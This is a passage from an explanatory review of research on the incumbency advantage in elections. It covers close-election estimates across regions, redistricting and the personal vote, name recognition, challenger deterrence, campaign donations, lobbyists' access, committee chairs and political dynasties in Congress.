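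| Elections | In power six months after the term should have ended (points) | Winning the next election (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +10 | +1* |
| Western Europe and North America | +26 | +21 |
| Latin America | −10* | −11* |
| Asia and Oceania | −17 | −23 |
| Africa | +42 | +12* |
| Autocracies in any region | +20 | −14 |

\* Not statistically significant at the 10% level.

In Western Europe and North America, narrowly winning an election has similar effects on the chance of winning the next one and the chance of being in power after the term should have ended, because winners who stay in power mostly do so by winning again. In autocracies, narrow winners are less likely to win the next election but more likely to be in power after their term should have ended.

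Postponing or cancelling elections helps to explain the difference. Descamps and colleagues divided countries into five equal groups by how democratic they were and looked at when the next election took place:

| Group of countries | On schedule | More than six months early | More than six months late, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least democratic fifth | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| Most democratic fifth | 74% | 24% | 2% |

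Early elections are about equally common in both groups. The groups differ greatly in how often elections are late or never happen, which lets a leader stay in office without facing voters. In the middle fifth, 7% of elections were late or never happened. Leaders in these countries have the smallest advantage, probably because voters often reject them and institutions are strong enough to make them leave.

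Leaders can also hold the election on time but rig it or make the campaign unfair. When an election was not free and fair, barely winning it raised a party's chance of winning another unfair election by 18 percentage points. Descamps and colleagues also split the advantage into staying in power after a fair election, after an unfair one, and without an election. Almost all of the advantage comes from fair elections in the strongest democracies, while in autocracies it comes mostly from unfair elections or from holding none.

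The figures for autocracies need some caution because the close-election method works only if nobody can control a close count. Narrow winners in autocracies were about 25 points more likely than narrow losers to have been in power six months before the election. Winning can't have caused that, so some incumbents were probably rigging close results. The 20-point advantage may therefore partly reflect the strength of already entrenched leaders.

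When Descamps and colleagues kept only elections that experts had judged free and fair, the advantage in autocracies fell to about zero, though with a wide margin of error. In Africa it remained at 40 points. This check is imperfect because experts may be more willing to call an election fair when the incumbent loses.

A national leader's advantage doesn't extend to everyone who holds office under that leader. Uganda has had the same president since 1986, but De Magalhães and Hirvonen find no measurable advantage for its members of parliament. They describe how dominant presidents in Africa deliberately replace legislators by controlling nominations, removing sitting members in party primaries and campaigning against reformers in their own party. This stops legislators from building their own support.

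## Name recognition, weak challengers and candidate quality

Voters may re-elect a member because they know the member's name or record, because no strong challenger is running, or because the member was already the better candidate. Researchers can't separate these causes using close elections, so they have looked for situations in which one varies while the others stay fixed.

### Old and new voters in the same district

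After each decade's redistricting, most House members run in a district that mixes people they already represented with people who previously had a different representative. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2000), in *Old voters, new voters, and the personal vote*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared how the same member did among old and new voters in House elections from 1872 to 1990.

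Both groups choose between the same two candidates in the same year, so a weak challenger, a gifted incumbent or a national swing should help or hurt the member in both parts of the district. The groups differ in the "personal vote", the support a member has built up by representing people. In a more recent study of redistricting, Born (2025) traces this support to members' help with constituents' individual problems, the public money they secure for their districts and name recognition.

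The two parts of the district may lean towards different parties, so the comparison has to allow for how each part normally votes. If V is the member's vote share and N is the normal share for the member's party, then:

personal vote = (V − N among old voters) − (V − N among new voters)

Here is an invented example:

| Part of the district (invented) | Party's normal vote (%) | Member's vote (%) | Difference (points) |
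|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| New | 49 | 52 | 3 |

The member's vote is 6 points higher among old voters than among new ones. The party leanings of the two areas account for 3 of those points, and the personal vote is the other 3. The member also beats the party's normal vote by 3 points among the new voters, who have never been constituents. A weak opponent, a better-funded campaign or plain ability could explain that lead.

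Born likens new voters to voters in an open seat, where neither candidate has the advantages of incumbency. The comparison holds for the personal vote but not for the quality of the challenger, because new voters still have to choose between the incumbent and whoever was willing to run against one. New voters may also have seen the incumbent on local television for years, or may meet the incumbent often during the campaign. Either would narrow the gap between old and new voters and make the personal vote look smaller than it is.

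The gap also varies from place to place. Desposato and Petrocik (2003) argue in *The Variable Incumbency Advantage* that how much worse a member does among new voters depends on those voters' party loyalties, short-term political conditions and how much attention the election gets. Hainmueller and colleagues report that Desposato and Petrocik found a larger incumbency advantage in areas where more voters had registered with the opposing party. That makes sense, because a member's own partisans would mostly vote for the member anyway. It also fits Jacobson's finding that the advantage shrank as voters became more loyal to their parties.

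Studies of redistricting can't separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of a known record. They count both a voter whose pension problem the member solved and a voter who has only seen the member's name on posters as old voters. Help for individual constituents can't be the whole explanation, since Stephen Ansolabehere and James Snyder reported in 2002 that incumbents also have an advantage in offices such as state auditor, where they have no opportunity to give such help. To measure the effect of a name alone, researchers need a candidate who has a familiar name but no record.

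### A familiar name without a record

Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Zechmeister invented a candidate for county council in Nashville and named him Ben Griffin. They put four signs with his name in yards outside an elementary school and sent out an online survey three days later, the local radio station WPLN reported. The school's parent-teacher association distributed the survey, according to WHYY's *Campaign signs influence how we vote more than you might realize*. Because Griffin was fictional, nobody could have supported him for his record.

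*Name Recognition and Candidate Support* (Kam and Zechmeister, 2013) relies mainly on three laboratory experiments, but it also includes a small field experiment. The laboratory experiments showed that recognising a name can raise support for a candidate. According to WPLN, this can happen even when people see the name for only a millisecond.

Voters seem to favor familiar names less out of affection than because they guess those candidates will win. Vanderbilt University (2011) reported that people preferred candidates with more familiar names and also thought those candidates had a better chance of winning. Kam and Zechmeister, who both worked there, explain this by saying that people want to back a likely winner and treat familiarity as a clue to who that is. If so, name recognition helps candidates partly by giving voters an impression of how others will vote.

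Kam (2013) limits the claim to races in which people have very little information. Green and colleagues (2016), reviewing such experiments, note that the effect of merely seeing a name seems to disappear once voters get other relevant information. In a House general election, the party label already tells most voters a lot. A familiar name probably matters more in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in local races the press barely covers.

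Green and colleagues also ran four randomised experiments with lawn signs in real campaigns. Donald Green, who led the work, told WHYY that signs add between 1 and 2 percentage points on average. This is well below the roughly 8 points that a party gains from barely winning a House seat, but a familiar name could be worth more than the signs' effect. A few weeks of signs add only a little to what voters have already heard, while a sitting member has had years of publicity. Signs may also win votes by showing that the neighbours support a candidate, rather than by making the name familiar. The experiments establish that familiarity can win votes without a record behind it, but they don't measure how much of a House member's advantage comes from it.

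### How much comes from weak challengers

Studies of challenger deterrence usually count a challenger as strong if that person has held elected office before, such as a state legislator running for the House. This crude measure misses a popular business owner or a well-known activist. Still, candidates with experience do better. Earlier studies collected in *How Much of the Incumbency Advantage is Due to Scare-Off?* (Hall and Snyder, 2013) suggest that experience is worth about 3 percentage points of the vote in House races.

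The value of deterrence to an incumbent depends on two quantities:

votes gained through deterrence = votes an experienced challenger would take × how much less likely one is to run because the incumbent is running

Suppose an experienced challenger reduces the incumbent's vote share by 3 points, and the incumbent's presence makes such a challenger 40 percentage points less likely to run. Deterrence would then add an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points to the incumbent's vote share.

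Cox and Katz (1996), in *Why Did the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. House Elections Grow?*, estimated such a model for House elections from 1948 to 1990. They concluded that, at least until 1980, most of the growth in the advantage came from the increasing benefit of facing an inexperienced opponent. For 1990, they attributed 29% of the advantage to deterrence. Steven Levitt and Catherine Wolfram (1997) attributed a large fraction of the advantage to deterrence, and nearly all of its growth since the 1960s to a decline in challengers' relative quality.

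Strong challengers choose which races to enter, which is a problem for both studies. Suppose that a challenger's experience lowers the incumbent's vote by 3 points, but that experienced politicians only challenge incumbents who have already lost 4 points to a scandal. Incumbents would do 7 points worse against experienced challengers than against others, and a simple comparison would overstate the effect of experience as 7 points.

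The second quantity is just as hard to measure. A rival may stay out because the incumbent is an outstanding campaigner, and would have avoided the same person in an open seat. Erikson and Titiunik (2015) call this quality-induced deterrence and distinguish it from the personal incumbency advantage. Districts also differ in how many experienced challengers they have. In a heavily Democratic district, Democrats hold most of the lower offices too, so few experienced Republicans are available to run for the House. Incumbents mostly represent safe districts, while open seats are more often in competitive ones, so comparing the two can overstate how much incumbents deter challengers.

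Hall and Snyder avoided much of this by using close elections. They looked at whether the parties' next candidates had held office before, not counting any experience the winner gained from winning the close election.

House incumbents showed almost no sign of deterring experienced challengers. Hall and Snyder found 678 House races from 1948 to 2010 in which the winner took no more than 52% of the vote. The losing party had an experienced candidate in 50.1% of these races and in 49.9% of the races that followed. The decline was larger for statewide offices, from 50.7% to 42.3%, and for state senates, from 25.8% to 21.2%.

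Their regressions use a wider set of races, in which the winner took up to 55%:

| Offices | Elections | Effect of a bare win on the chance of winning next time (points) | Effect on the party's lead in candidate experience (points, with 95% interval) | Share of the advantage due to deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 1948–2010 | 866 | 41 | 12 (−7 to 31) | 6% |
| Statewide offices, 1970–2010 | 607 | 43 | 15 (−5 to 34) | 7% |
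| State senates, 1978–2010 | 937 | 30 | 10 (−6 to 26) | 5% |

The lead in experience is the difference between the two parties' chances of fielding an experienced candidate. None of the three effects on it is clearly different from zero.

To calculate the last column, Hall and Snyder assumed, based on earlier research, that experience raises a candidate's chance of winning half as much as holding the seat does. For the House, half of the 41-point advantage is 20.5 percentage points, and 12% of that is about 2.5 points, or 6% of the advantage. The published version of 2015 reports the same overall range of 5–7%.

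The 41 appears in both steps and cancels out, so the share is half the lead in experience and is just as uncertain. If the lead were 31 points, the top of the interval for the House, deterrence would explain 15.5% of the advantage. It would explain 31% if experience also helped as much as incumbency, which Hall and Snyder consider unrealistic. Their data are consistent with a moderate role for deterrence in close House seats, but it is hard to see how it could be the main cause there.

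### Why the estimates differ

*Challenger Quality and the Incumbency Advantage* (Ban, Llaudet and Snyder, 2014) reports a higher figure, estimated with an instrumental variable. It covers state senate elections from 2002 to 2010 in 11 states with legislative term limits. A lower-house member who reaches the limit can't keep the seat, and so has less to lose by running for the senate, even against a strong incumbent. The researchers used home addresses to count how many such members lived in each senate district. Incumbent senators faced an experienced challenger in 47% of races where at least one lived in the district, compared with 7% where none did.

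Term limits shouldn't depend on whether the local senator is weak, so researchers can use them as an instrument to correct for rivals choosing their races. In one version of the analysis, with 929 races, an experienced challenger took 3.5 points from the senator according to an ordinary regression and 4.5 according to the instrumental estimate. In another, with 504 races, the figures were 4.9 and 6.9. If strong rivals had mainly chosen to run against weak senators, the instrumental estimates should have been smaller than the ordinary ones. Ban and colleagues infer that rivals respond mostly to things researchers can measure, such as the district's party leanings, though the estimates are too noisy to exclude a modest bias.

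They then calculated, more tentatively, that deterrence was worth 2 to 3 points, or 30–40% of the incumbency advantage. This share seems too high, because they divided by an estimate of the advantage that holds challenger experience constant and so leaves out deterrence. Adding the deterrence effect back to get the total advantage lowers the share to between 24% and 30%.

The other reason is how they coded experience. In an open seat, their measure compares the experience of both parties' candidates, but when a senator runs again, it counts only the challenger's. If an experienced Democrat faces a novice for an open seat, the measure shows a Democratic lead. If that Democrat wins and faces another novice next time, the lead disappears, even though no challenger was deterred. The estimated effect of an incumbent's presence may therefore include changes that have nothing to do with deterrence.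 Hall and Snyder's design is better suited to isolating deterrence.

Their estimate covers only seats where the last race was nearly tied. Ambitious rivals can see that such a seat is winnable, and many have little to lose because they have reached a term limit or their own office is up for election in a different year. They might wait if the seat were safer.

If incumbents' deterrence of challengers were weak in close seats but strong in safer ones, the total incumbency advantage should be larger in safer seats, unless another part of the advantage were smaller there. Hainmueller and colleagues found no such increase in the moderately safe statewide races they studied. In 2009, Shigeo Hirano and James Snyder also found little evidence that incumbency itself deters challengers in state legislative races, after accounting for each district's competitiveness. The results could still be different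 in landslide seats.

### How quality can look like an incumbency advantage

Experience is only one part of a candidate's quality, and differences in quality can produce an apparent advantage even if voters don't care who holds the office. Andrew Eggers set out a simple model of this in *Quality-Based Explanations of Incumbency Effects* (2017). In a district split evenly between two parties, candidate a's share of the vote against candidate b is:

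V = 1/2 + (q(a) − q(b)) + g(I(a) − I(b))

- q(a) and q(b) are the candidates' qualities, measured by the share of the vote they are worth.
- I(a) is 1 if a is the incumbent and 0 if not, and I(b) works the same way for b.
- g is what voters add for incumbency itself, whatever the candidate's quality.

Suppose that g is zero and that the candidates of parties A and B, each with a quality of 0.05, have just tied. A coin toss decides the winner, who runs again. The loser quits, and the losing party's next candidate has a quality of only 0.01. If A won the toss, its next share is 0.5 + (0.05 − 0.01) = 54%. If A lost, its share is 0.5 + (0.01 − 0.05) = 46%. A regression discontinuity design would show an advantage of 8 points, about what Lee found for the House, even though holding office won no votes.

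A world in which incumbency does matter can give exactly the same result:

| World (invented) | A's next vote after winning | A's next vote after losing | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0, and the loser's replacement is 4 points weaker | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| g = 0.04, and both candidates run again | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

In the second world, incumbency is worth 4 points but the measured advantage is 8. If party A loses, it has no incumbent in the next election and party B does, so the comparison includes the benefit twice. Erikson and Titiunik pointed out this double-counting. It is one reason Lee's figure looks larger than the older estimates, which include the benefit once.

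In the first world, the coin toss is fair, and the difference arises afterwards, in who runs next. Deterrence could explain this difference, but Eggers points out that many other things could too. The loser may have quit because of debts or exhaustion, and a candidate who nearly won is likely to be better than the next one the party can find. Better data on close elections wouldn't solve this problem. De Magalhães and Hirvonen cite studies from 2018 and 2025 in which real ties, settled by lot, gave much the same estimates as close elections.

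### What differences in quality can and cannot explain

How large would the drop in quality have to be in practice? Some losers run again and some winners don't. If replacements are d points weaker than the candidates they replace, the apparent advantage is:

2 × (share of winners who run again − share of losers who run again) × d

With Lee's shares for all House races, 88% and 20%, replacements would have to be about 6 points weaker to produce an 8-point advantage. With the 33-point difference that De Magalhães and Hirvonen found among narrow winners and losers, they would have to be about 12 points weaker. Experience in office is worth only about 3 points, and Hall and Snyder found that the losing party's next House candidate was just as likely to have it. Replacements would therefore have to be much weaker in ways these records don't capture, such as charm or energy. Quality may well explain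 part of the House advantage but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The model is more useful for explaining why some parties do worse after winning. If the law bars a winning mayor from running again but the loser can run, the winner's party needs a new candidate. With the numbers in the example, that party's apparent advantage would be −8 points. This may partly explain the disadvantage of mayors' parties in Brazil, where term limits apply, even if mayors don't neglect the job in their last term.

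Candidate quality is less useful for explaining why Indian members of parliament were at a disadvantage in the 1990s, because the estimates of that disadvantage follow individual candidates. A candidate has the same quality whether she narrowly wins or narrowly loses. De Magalhães and Hirvonen explain that quality can then affect the estimates only through who chooses to run, for example if winners attract stronger opponents than losers do.

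Differences in quality also can't easily explain a gap between old and new voters after redistricting. Both groups choose between the same two candidates, so q(a) − q(b) is the same for both and cancels when their results are compared. Old voters could still know more about the member's quality, but they would have learned it from the member's time in office. Once the party leanings of the two areas are accounted for, a gap in the member's favour means that the member gained votes by representing people.

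## Campaign money, contacts and control of the agenda

Taking office also gives a politician advantages that don't depend on what voters think. Donors give more, people with business before the legislature want to know members and their staff, and a few members decide which bills go forward. Any of these might help a member win again, but most of the evidence measures what office is worth to donors and lobbyists rather than how many votes it brings.

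### Donors who want access

*The financial incumbency advantage* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2014) measures how much campaign money comes from holding office by comparing donations after narrow wins and narrow losses. It covers House elections from 1980 to 2006 and state legislative elections from 1990 to 2010. In both, barely winning a seat raised the party's share of donations in the next race by about 20 to 25 percentage points. The Election Law Blog put the value of incumbency at about half a million dollars, mostly from business groups.

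The extra money came mainly from groups seeking access, meaning a chance to make their case to lawmakers. These groups can work with a winner from either party, and they gain little from backing a candidate who loses, even one they like. New members gained about as much extra money as long-serving ones, so donors don't seem to have been paying for experience.

A gain of 20 to 25 points means that a party received about 40% of the money after a bare loss and just over 60% after a bare win. As with votes, this comparison counts the benefit of incumbency twice, because the party faces an incumbent after a loss and has one after a win. In any one race, the incumbent had roughly $3 for every $2 the challenger had.

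### Small donors stopped favouring incumbents

Voters have become more loyal to their parties since the 1980s, and incumbents' electoral advantage has shrunk. *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, by Myers, Silfa and colleagues including Fouirnaies and Hall, examines whether donors have changed in the same way, using data from more than 86,000 general elections up to 2022.

They looked separately at donations from individuals and from corporate political action committees (PACs), which give to candidates on behalf of companies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much barely winning raised a party's share of each kind of donation and of the vote, in elections up to 2010 and in later ones.

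| Office | All donations | Corporate PACs | Individuals | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 24 → 15 | 49 → 65 | 14 → 3 | 11 → 5 |
| Statewide executive offices | 24 → 13 | 39 → 36 | 22 → 8 | 10 → 0 |
| State legislatures | 23 → 17 | 50 → 52 | 15 → 7 | 11 → 6 |

The overall financial advantage fell by a quarter to a half, and individual donors account for the fall. Among people giving less than $200, the advantage dropped from about 18 points to 3, which is no longer clearly different from zero. Among people who made at least ten donations, it fell only from 27 points to 23.

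Corporate PACs kept favouring incumbents, and in Congress they did so more strongly than before. That rise may not extend to other offices, because when Myers and colleagues combined all the offices and used a different version of the method, the corporate figure was 46 points in both periods.

This split fits the access explanation. A company that needs a hearing on a tax bill cares a great deal whether the candidate already holds the seat, while someone who gives $50 online to help their party win has little reason to.

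### Why more money does not prove more votes

Donors who want access give more to candidates who already look likely to win. Suppose that holding a seat adds 8 points to a member's vote because people know the member's name, and that donors respond by giving an extra $500,000, which changes no votes. A study of close elections would find that office raises both votes and donations, but it would find the same if the donations had produced all 8 points.

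The changes since 2010 give some reason to doubt that money is the main cause. In Congress, incumbents' advantage in votes fell by more than half even as corporate donors favoured them more strongly. In statewide executive offices, candidates who had barely won still received a larger share of the money afterwards, but no longer received more votes. The study has only about 640 of these races, so its estimates are rough. But incumbents' advantages in total donations and in votes did fall together, which could mean that money matters, or that small donors and voters both became more partisan.

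Changes in campaign rules offer better evidence because they alter how much candidates can raise or spend for reasons unrelated to their popularity. In *Essays on Campaign Finance and Political Power*, Fouirnaies (2015) studied spending limits in elections to the British House of Commons from 1885 to 2010. The formula treated borough and county constituencies differently, so reclassifying a borough as a county raised its limit. Higher limits led to fewer candidates and less competition. They also helped incumbents and widened the gap between incumbents' and challengers' spending on advertising and campaign managers.

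A study summarised by the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group, also found that incumbents lost much of their advantage in money and votes when the public paid for campaigns.

These results make it likely that money explains part of the incumbency advantage. They don't show how much, partly because the same rules also affect who runs. Public funding may help a challenger buy advertisements, or lead a stronger challenger to enter the race. The second effect would involve challenger deterrence as much as money.

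### Office and personal wealth

Politicians may also become richer themselves. *Dynamic returns to political tenure* (2026) compares the wealth at death of men who narrowly won and narrowly lost elections to the Dutch Lower House between 1848 and 1917.

A simple comparison would not show which years in office paid off, because someone who wins once is more likely to win again. If only the first two terms matter, then:

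gain from barely winning the first election = value of the first term + (rise in the chance of a second term × value of the second term)

Suppose first-time winners died 10,000 guilders richer than losers, winning made a second term 40 percentage points more likely, and a second term was worth 10,000 guilders. The second term would account for 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 guilders of the difference, leaving 6,000 for the first. Researchers can estimate the value of the second term from close elections among members who were already in office, then subtract its contribution to find the value of the first.

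The gains came from the first and second terms and were worth several years' salary. Later terms added nothing substantial. If members had been enriching themselves in office, their wealth would probably have kept growing with longer service. The study instead favours career-based explanations, such as better jobs afterwards.

The Dutch result concerns one parliament more than a century ago, and it measures politicians' wealth at death, which can't have helped them win their own elections. It is relevant because family money may help the next generation enter politics.

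### What a contact is worth when a senator leaves

The value of contacts is hard to measure because well-connected people are often capable and well informed too. A former Senate aide who succeeds as a lobbyist may be selling access to the senator or knowledge of a subject such as drug patents.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated these explanations by showing that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. After the departure, the lobbyist knows as much about patents as before, but the senator no longer has a vote.

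The data came from reports that lobbying firms must file on what each client pays and which lobbyists serve it. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues followed former congressional staff in these reports from 1998 to 2008. In simplified form, their regression was:

log of revenue = the lobbyist's usual level + β × number of former employers still in Congress + the trend for lobbyists tied to the same party and chamber

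The lobbyist's usual level accounts for ability, education and anything else that stays constant. The trend accounts for events that affect many lobbyists at once, such as a party losing control of the Senate. β measures what remains, which is the value of having a former employer in Congress.

This is a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among people affected by an event with the change among similar people who were unaffected.

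For the median former staffer, a 24% drop is about $182,000 a year. The measure counts the full value of every contract a lobbyist worked on, even if several colleagues shared it, so the drop is not a fall in salary.

The timing makes other explanations less likely. Revenue dropped in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20% lower three years later. It had not declined in the years before, as it might have if weak senators tended to hire staff who became weak lobbyists. Former staff were also less likely to work as lobbyists once their senator had left.

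The loss depended on the politician's power. Lobbyists lost about 36% when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes, and 31% when the senator sat on Appropriations, which divides up federal spending. They lost 35% when a member of Ways and Means, the House tax committee, left. There was no clear loss when the politician sat on none of the leading money committees. The average effect for House members was also too small to distinguish from zero.

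Part of a contact's value therefore depends on whether that person still holds office. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call such connections "a perishable asset". Most of the revenue remained, however. Some of it probably reflected expertise, and some may have come from other contacts in Congress, which the study did not count.

The estimate for senators rests on only 88 lobbyists who lost a connection, but a loss of skill can't easily explain the sudden drop. The drop shows what clients would pay for access, but not whether they got the laws they wanted or whether contacts win votes for the senator. Contacts could win votes indirectly, for example if lobbyists raise money for the senator they once worked for.

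### What committee chairs and Speakers decide

Agenda control is most visible in committees, where legislators work on bills before the whole chamber votes. Berry and Fowler, in *The power of committee chairs*, describe what a chair in Congress can do:

- hire, fire and direct most of the committee's staff
- send bills to subcommittees
- schedule or block hearings, and the meetings at which members amend a bill
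- run the committee's meetings.

In state legislatures, the Speaker, who presides over the lower house, may also choose committee chairs and members and decide which committee receives a bill. These powers vary widely between states.

Suppose most members of a legislature would vote for a bill to tighten pollution limits, but the chair of the energy committee opposes it. The chair never schedules a hearing, so the old limits stay in place and no member has to vote against the bill.

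Political scientists disagree about how far a chair can defy the majority. Some theories treat chairs and party leaders as agents of the whole chamber or of the majority party, who can lead only in directions their members support. On that view, the chair in the example would soon have to give way.

### What donors pay for control of the agenda

Fouirnaies (2018), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, used donations to test whether these positions carry real power. Companies give money to legislators, yet most studies find that donations have no clear effect on how legislators vote. But those studies miss cases in which a chair stops a bill before it comes to a vote.

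He collected more than 45,000 records, each covering one legislator in one session, from all 99 state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2012. He compared donations to the same legislator before and after the legislator took a leadership post, allowing for changes in donations to other members of the chamber.

The average legislator received 1.34% of the money that industries gave to members of the chamber. Becoming a committee chair added 0.17 percentage points to that share, becoming a party leader added 0.87, and becoming Speaker or presiding officer added 1.75. In a separate analysis of lower houses, the gain from becoming Speaker was about 1.4 points where Speakers had the fewest formal powers and 2.6 where they had the most. This difference is only a correlation, because states with powerful Speakers may differ in other ways.

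Industries also aimed their money at the chair who regulated them. When a legislator took over the committee relevant to an industry, that industry's donations to the legislator rose from about 2% of its total to 3.3%. Donations from other industries rose from about 1.5% to 1.8%. The difference between the two changes is:

(3.3 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 1.5) = 1.0 percentage point

A fuller regression gave almost the same result, 0.94. An energy company would have little reason to favour the energy chair in particular if donors were only rewarding rising politicians or responding to leaders who asked everyone for money. In an earlier version of this work in his thesis, Fouirnaies found that the targeting was strongest where committees could keep bills from reaching a vote. The targeting is good evidence that donors believe chairs have power of their own, but weaker evidence that the donations changed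 policy, since donors can be wrong about what their money buys.

The amount party leaders gained from their posts almost tripled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Fouirnaies thinks this may be because leaders became more powerful or easier to influence. Parties may instead have begun to expect more fundraising from their leaders. To separate these explanations, he looked only at the weeks just after an election, when few legislators are raising money. The leaders' gain still grew by 0.04 points a year, but the standard error was 0.03, so the test is inconclusive.

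Leaders also have a personal reason to oppose limits on donations. When states allowed companies to give unlimited amounts, the share of industry money going to party leaders and committee chairs rose by 13 percentage points. So the legislators who gain most from loose rules are also best placed to keep stricter limits off the agenda.

### Do committee posts bring money home?

Members of Congress compete for seats on important committees partly because they hope to win federal money for the people they represent. The raw figures seem to support that hope. In the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee obtained more than twice as much money as other senators through earmarks, which are sums set aside for particular projects.

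In *Cardinals or Clerics?*, Berry and Fowler (2016) found that selection explains this gap. Senators who joined Appropriations in the second of these Congresses were getting about as much as its existing members before they joined. Perhaps they were good at winning projects, or their states had greater needs.

Berry and Fowler used decades of federal spending data to track members of Congress as they joined or left committees. A seat on Appropriations brought no detectable increase in spending in the member's district, even from programmes that the member's own subcommittee oversaw.

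The exceptions were the chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees, nicknamed "cardinals", and the senior members from the minority party. They brought home significantly more money, but only from programmes under their own subcommittee.

Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, found a similar pattern for influence over laws. They measured influence by how far a member's own bills got, how much the member received in campaign donations, and how much the member's former staff earned as lobbyists. Becoming chair of an important committee raised a member's influence significantly, while an ordinary seat made little difference. Members had more success in moving bills while they were chair, but not before or after.

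This seems to conflict with the heavy losses among lobbyists whose former employers had sat on Finance, Appropriations or Ways and Means. Selection could explain some of the difference, since powerful senators may be more likely to get those seats. But Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that lobbyists earned more when a former employer joined Finance or Ways and Means, which is harder to explain by selection. The two sets of results are more consistent for chairs than for ordinary members.

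### Power over decisions is not the same as a safe seat

A committee chair who blocks a bill has power over that decision even if no voters hear about it. That power helps the chair stay in office only if it brings in votes, discourages opponents or changes the election rules.

Power in the legislature could help incumbents win re-election through campaign money, if money wins votes, or through the extra spending that subcommittee chairs secure for their districts, if voters reward it. Party leaders may also use their control of the agenda to protect their members, for example by blocking a vote on a bill that would divide the party. Ordinary members would then benefit from power they don't hold themselves.

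Still, a member's own control of the agenda is unlikely to explain most of the incumbency advantage in the House. Most members chair no committee or subcommittee, and newcomers almost never do, yet the advantage appears after a single narrow win. Ordinary committee seats also bring in too little federal spending to explain much of the advantage.

The link is much more direct for national leaders who can postpone an election than for committee chairs, who cannot, and who lose the post if they lose their seat at the next election.

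### What ends when the holder leaves

When a chair retires, control of the agenda passes to the next chair, and a daughter who wins the retiring chair's House seat normally starts as an ordinary member. Companies seeking access will mostly shift their donations to the new chair. But Berry and Fowler found that donations often rise just before a member becomes chair, so an heir who looks certain to win might attract some of this money before taking office.

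A former senator can still introduce a relative to colleagues, donors and party officials, but the lobbyist study suggests these introductions lose value as those people leave their posts. Ties to a whole party or a large group of relatives may last longer because they don't depend on one person.

Personal wealth is the easiest of these advantages to pass on. Heirs can receive it whether or not anyone they know still holds office, and they can use it to pay for a campaign or to live on while they run.

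## Relatives of long-serving members in the US and Argentine Congresses

About 9% of the people who served in the US Congress between 1789 and 1996 had a relative who entered it after them. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, tested whether a member's time in office made a relative's later entry more likely. They used Congress's biographical directory to trace family ties among more than 11,000 members. Most ties are between close relatives, such as parents and children or siblings, but some are between cousins. The largest family, the Breckinridges, sent 17 members to Congress between 1789 and 1978.

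Among members who served more than one term, 9.5% had a relative enter Congress later, compared with 6.9% of those who served only one. Selection could explain that gap, since a family's talent or wealth might help both the member win re-election and the relative win a seat.

### Family traits and the effect of power

Dal Bó and colleagues set out the problem in a small model. They use "political capital" to mean anything about a person that helps in gaining power, including talent, education, contacts and a known name. Power depends on capital and luck, and an heir's capital depends on both the predecessor's capital and the predecessor's power:

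power = a + b × capital + luck

heir's capital = d × predecessor's capital + g × predecessor's power

- a is a constant, and b is how much power each unit of capital brings.
- d is how much capital passes down the family regardless of whether the predecessor gains power. Talent and old money belong here.
- g is how much the predecessor's power adds to the heir's capital, for example by making the surname famous or by giving the heir friends among party leaders.

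If g is above zero, political power is self-perpetuating, because holding it makes the next generation more likely to get it. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

heir's power = a + (b × d × predecessor's capital) + (b × g × predecessor's power) + heir's luck

Historical records show how long the predecessor held power but not how much capital he started with. A plain regression of heirs' power on predecessors' power therefore gives roughly d + b × g, and nothing in it reveals how much comes from each part. (The d part counts for somewhat less when luck matters a lot, because lucky predecessors have more power than their capital would suggest.)

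The invented numbers below, with a = 0 and b = 1, compare a world where only family traits matter with one where only power matters.

| Predecessor (invented) | Capital | Luck | Power | Heir's expected power if d = 0.4 and g = 0 | Heir's expected power if d = 0 and g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 20 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Clara | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Anna's and Ben's heirs do equally well in both worlds, so comparing them can't separate d from g. Clara has the same capital as Anna but gained more power through luck, so her heir does better than Anna's only if power itself helps the next generation. To test for g, researchers therefore need to study politicians who kept power by luck.

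### Members who barely won a second term

Dal Bó and colleagues used close elections as the source of that luck, looking at House members who were running for re-election for the first time. Of the 267 who won by less than 2.5 points, 8.2% later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6% of the 253 who lost by less than 2.5 points. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1.

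Everyone in this comparison had already served a term, so it measures the effect of staying longer in Congress, not of being elected in the first place. Studies in the Philippines, Norway and the United Kingdom have tested the effect of being elected at all.

The 4.7-point difference understates the effect of a longer career in Congress, because some of the losers ran again later and returned. Dal Bó and colleagues corrected for this by using the narrow win as an instrumental variable for serving more than one term. If a quarter of the narrow losers eventually returned, for example, winning would have raised the chance of a longer career by 75 percentage points instead of 100, and the effect would be 4.7 divided by 0.75, or about 6.3 points.

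Their estimates vary with the range of races they include:

| Winning or losing margin | Members | Effect of serving more than one term on the chance of a later relative in Congress (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 points | 508 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Up to 5 points | 1,049 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Up to 25 points (preferred) | 3,035 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Any margin | 4,217 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

About 5.8% of House members who served a single term had a later relative in Congress, so an effect of 6 points would double the chance, and an effect of 3.6 points would raise it by about 60%. An earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder's *Political Dynasties* (2007), put the increase at about 70%. A doubling is therefore better read as the upper end of a plausible range than as a precise result.

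The first extra terms seem to matter most. In a version that counts every two-year Congress a member served in, going from one to two adds about 3 percentage points, and going from four to five adds about half that. This would make sense if members become known at home and settled in the party by their second term, and later terms add less.

### How far the close races can be trusted

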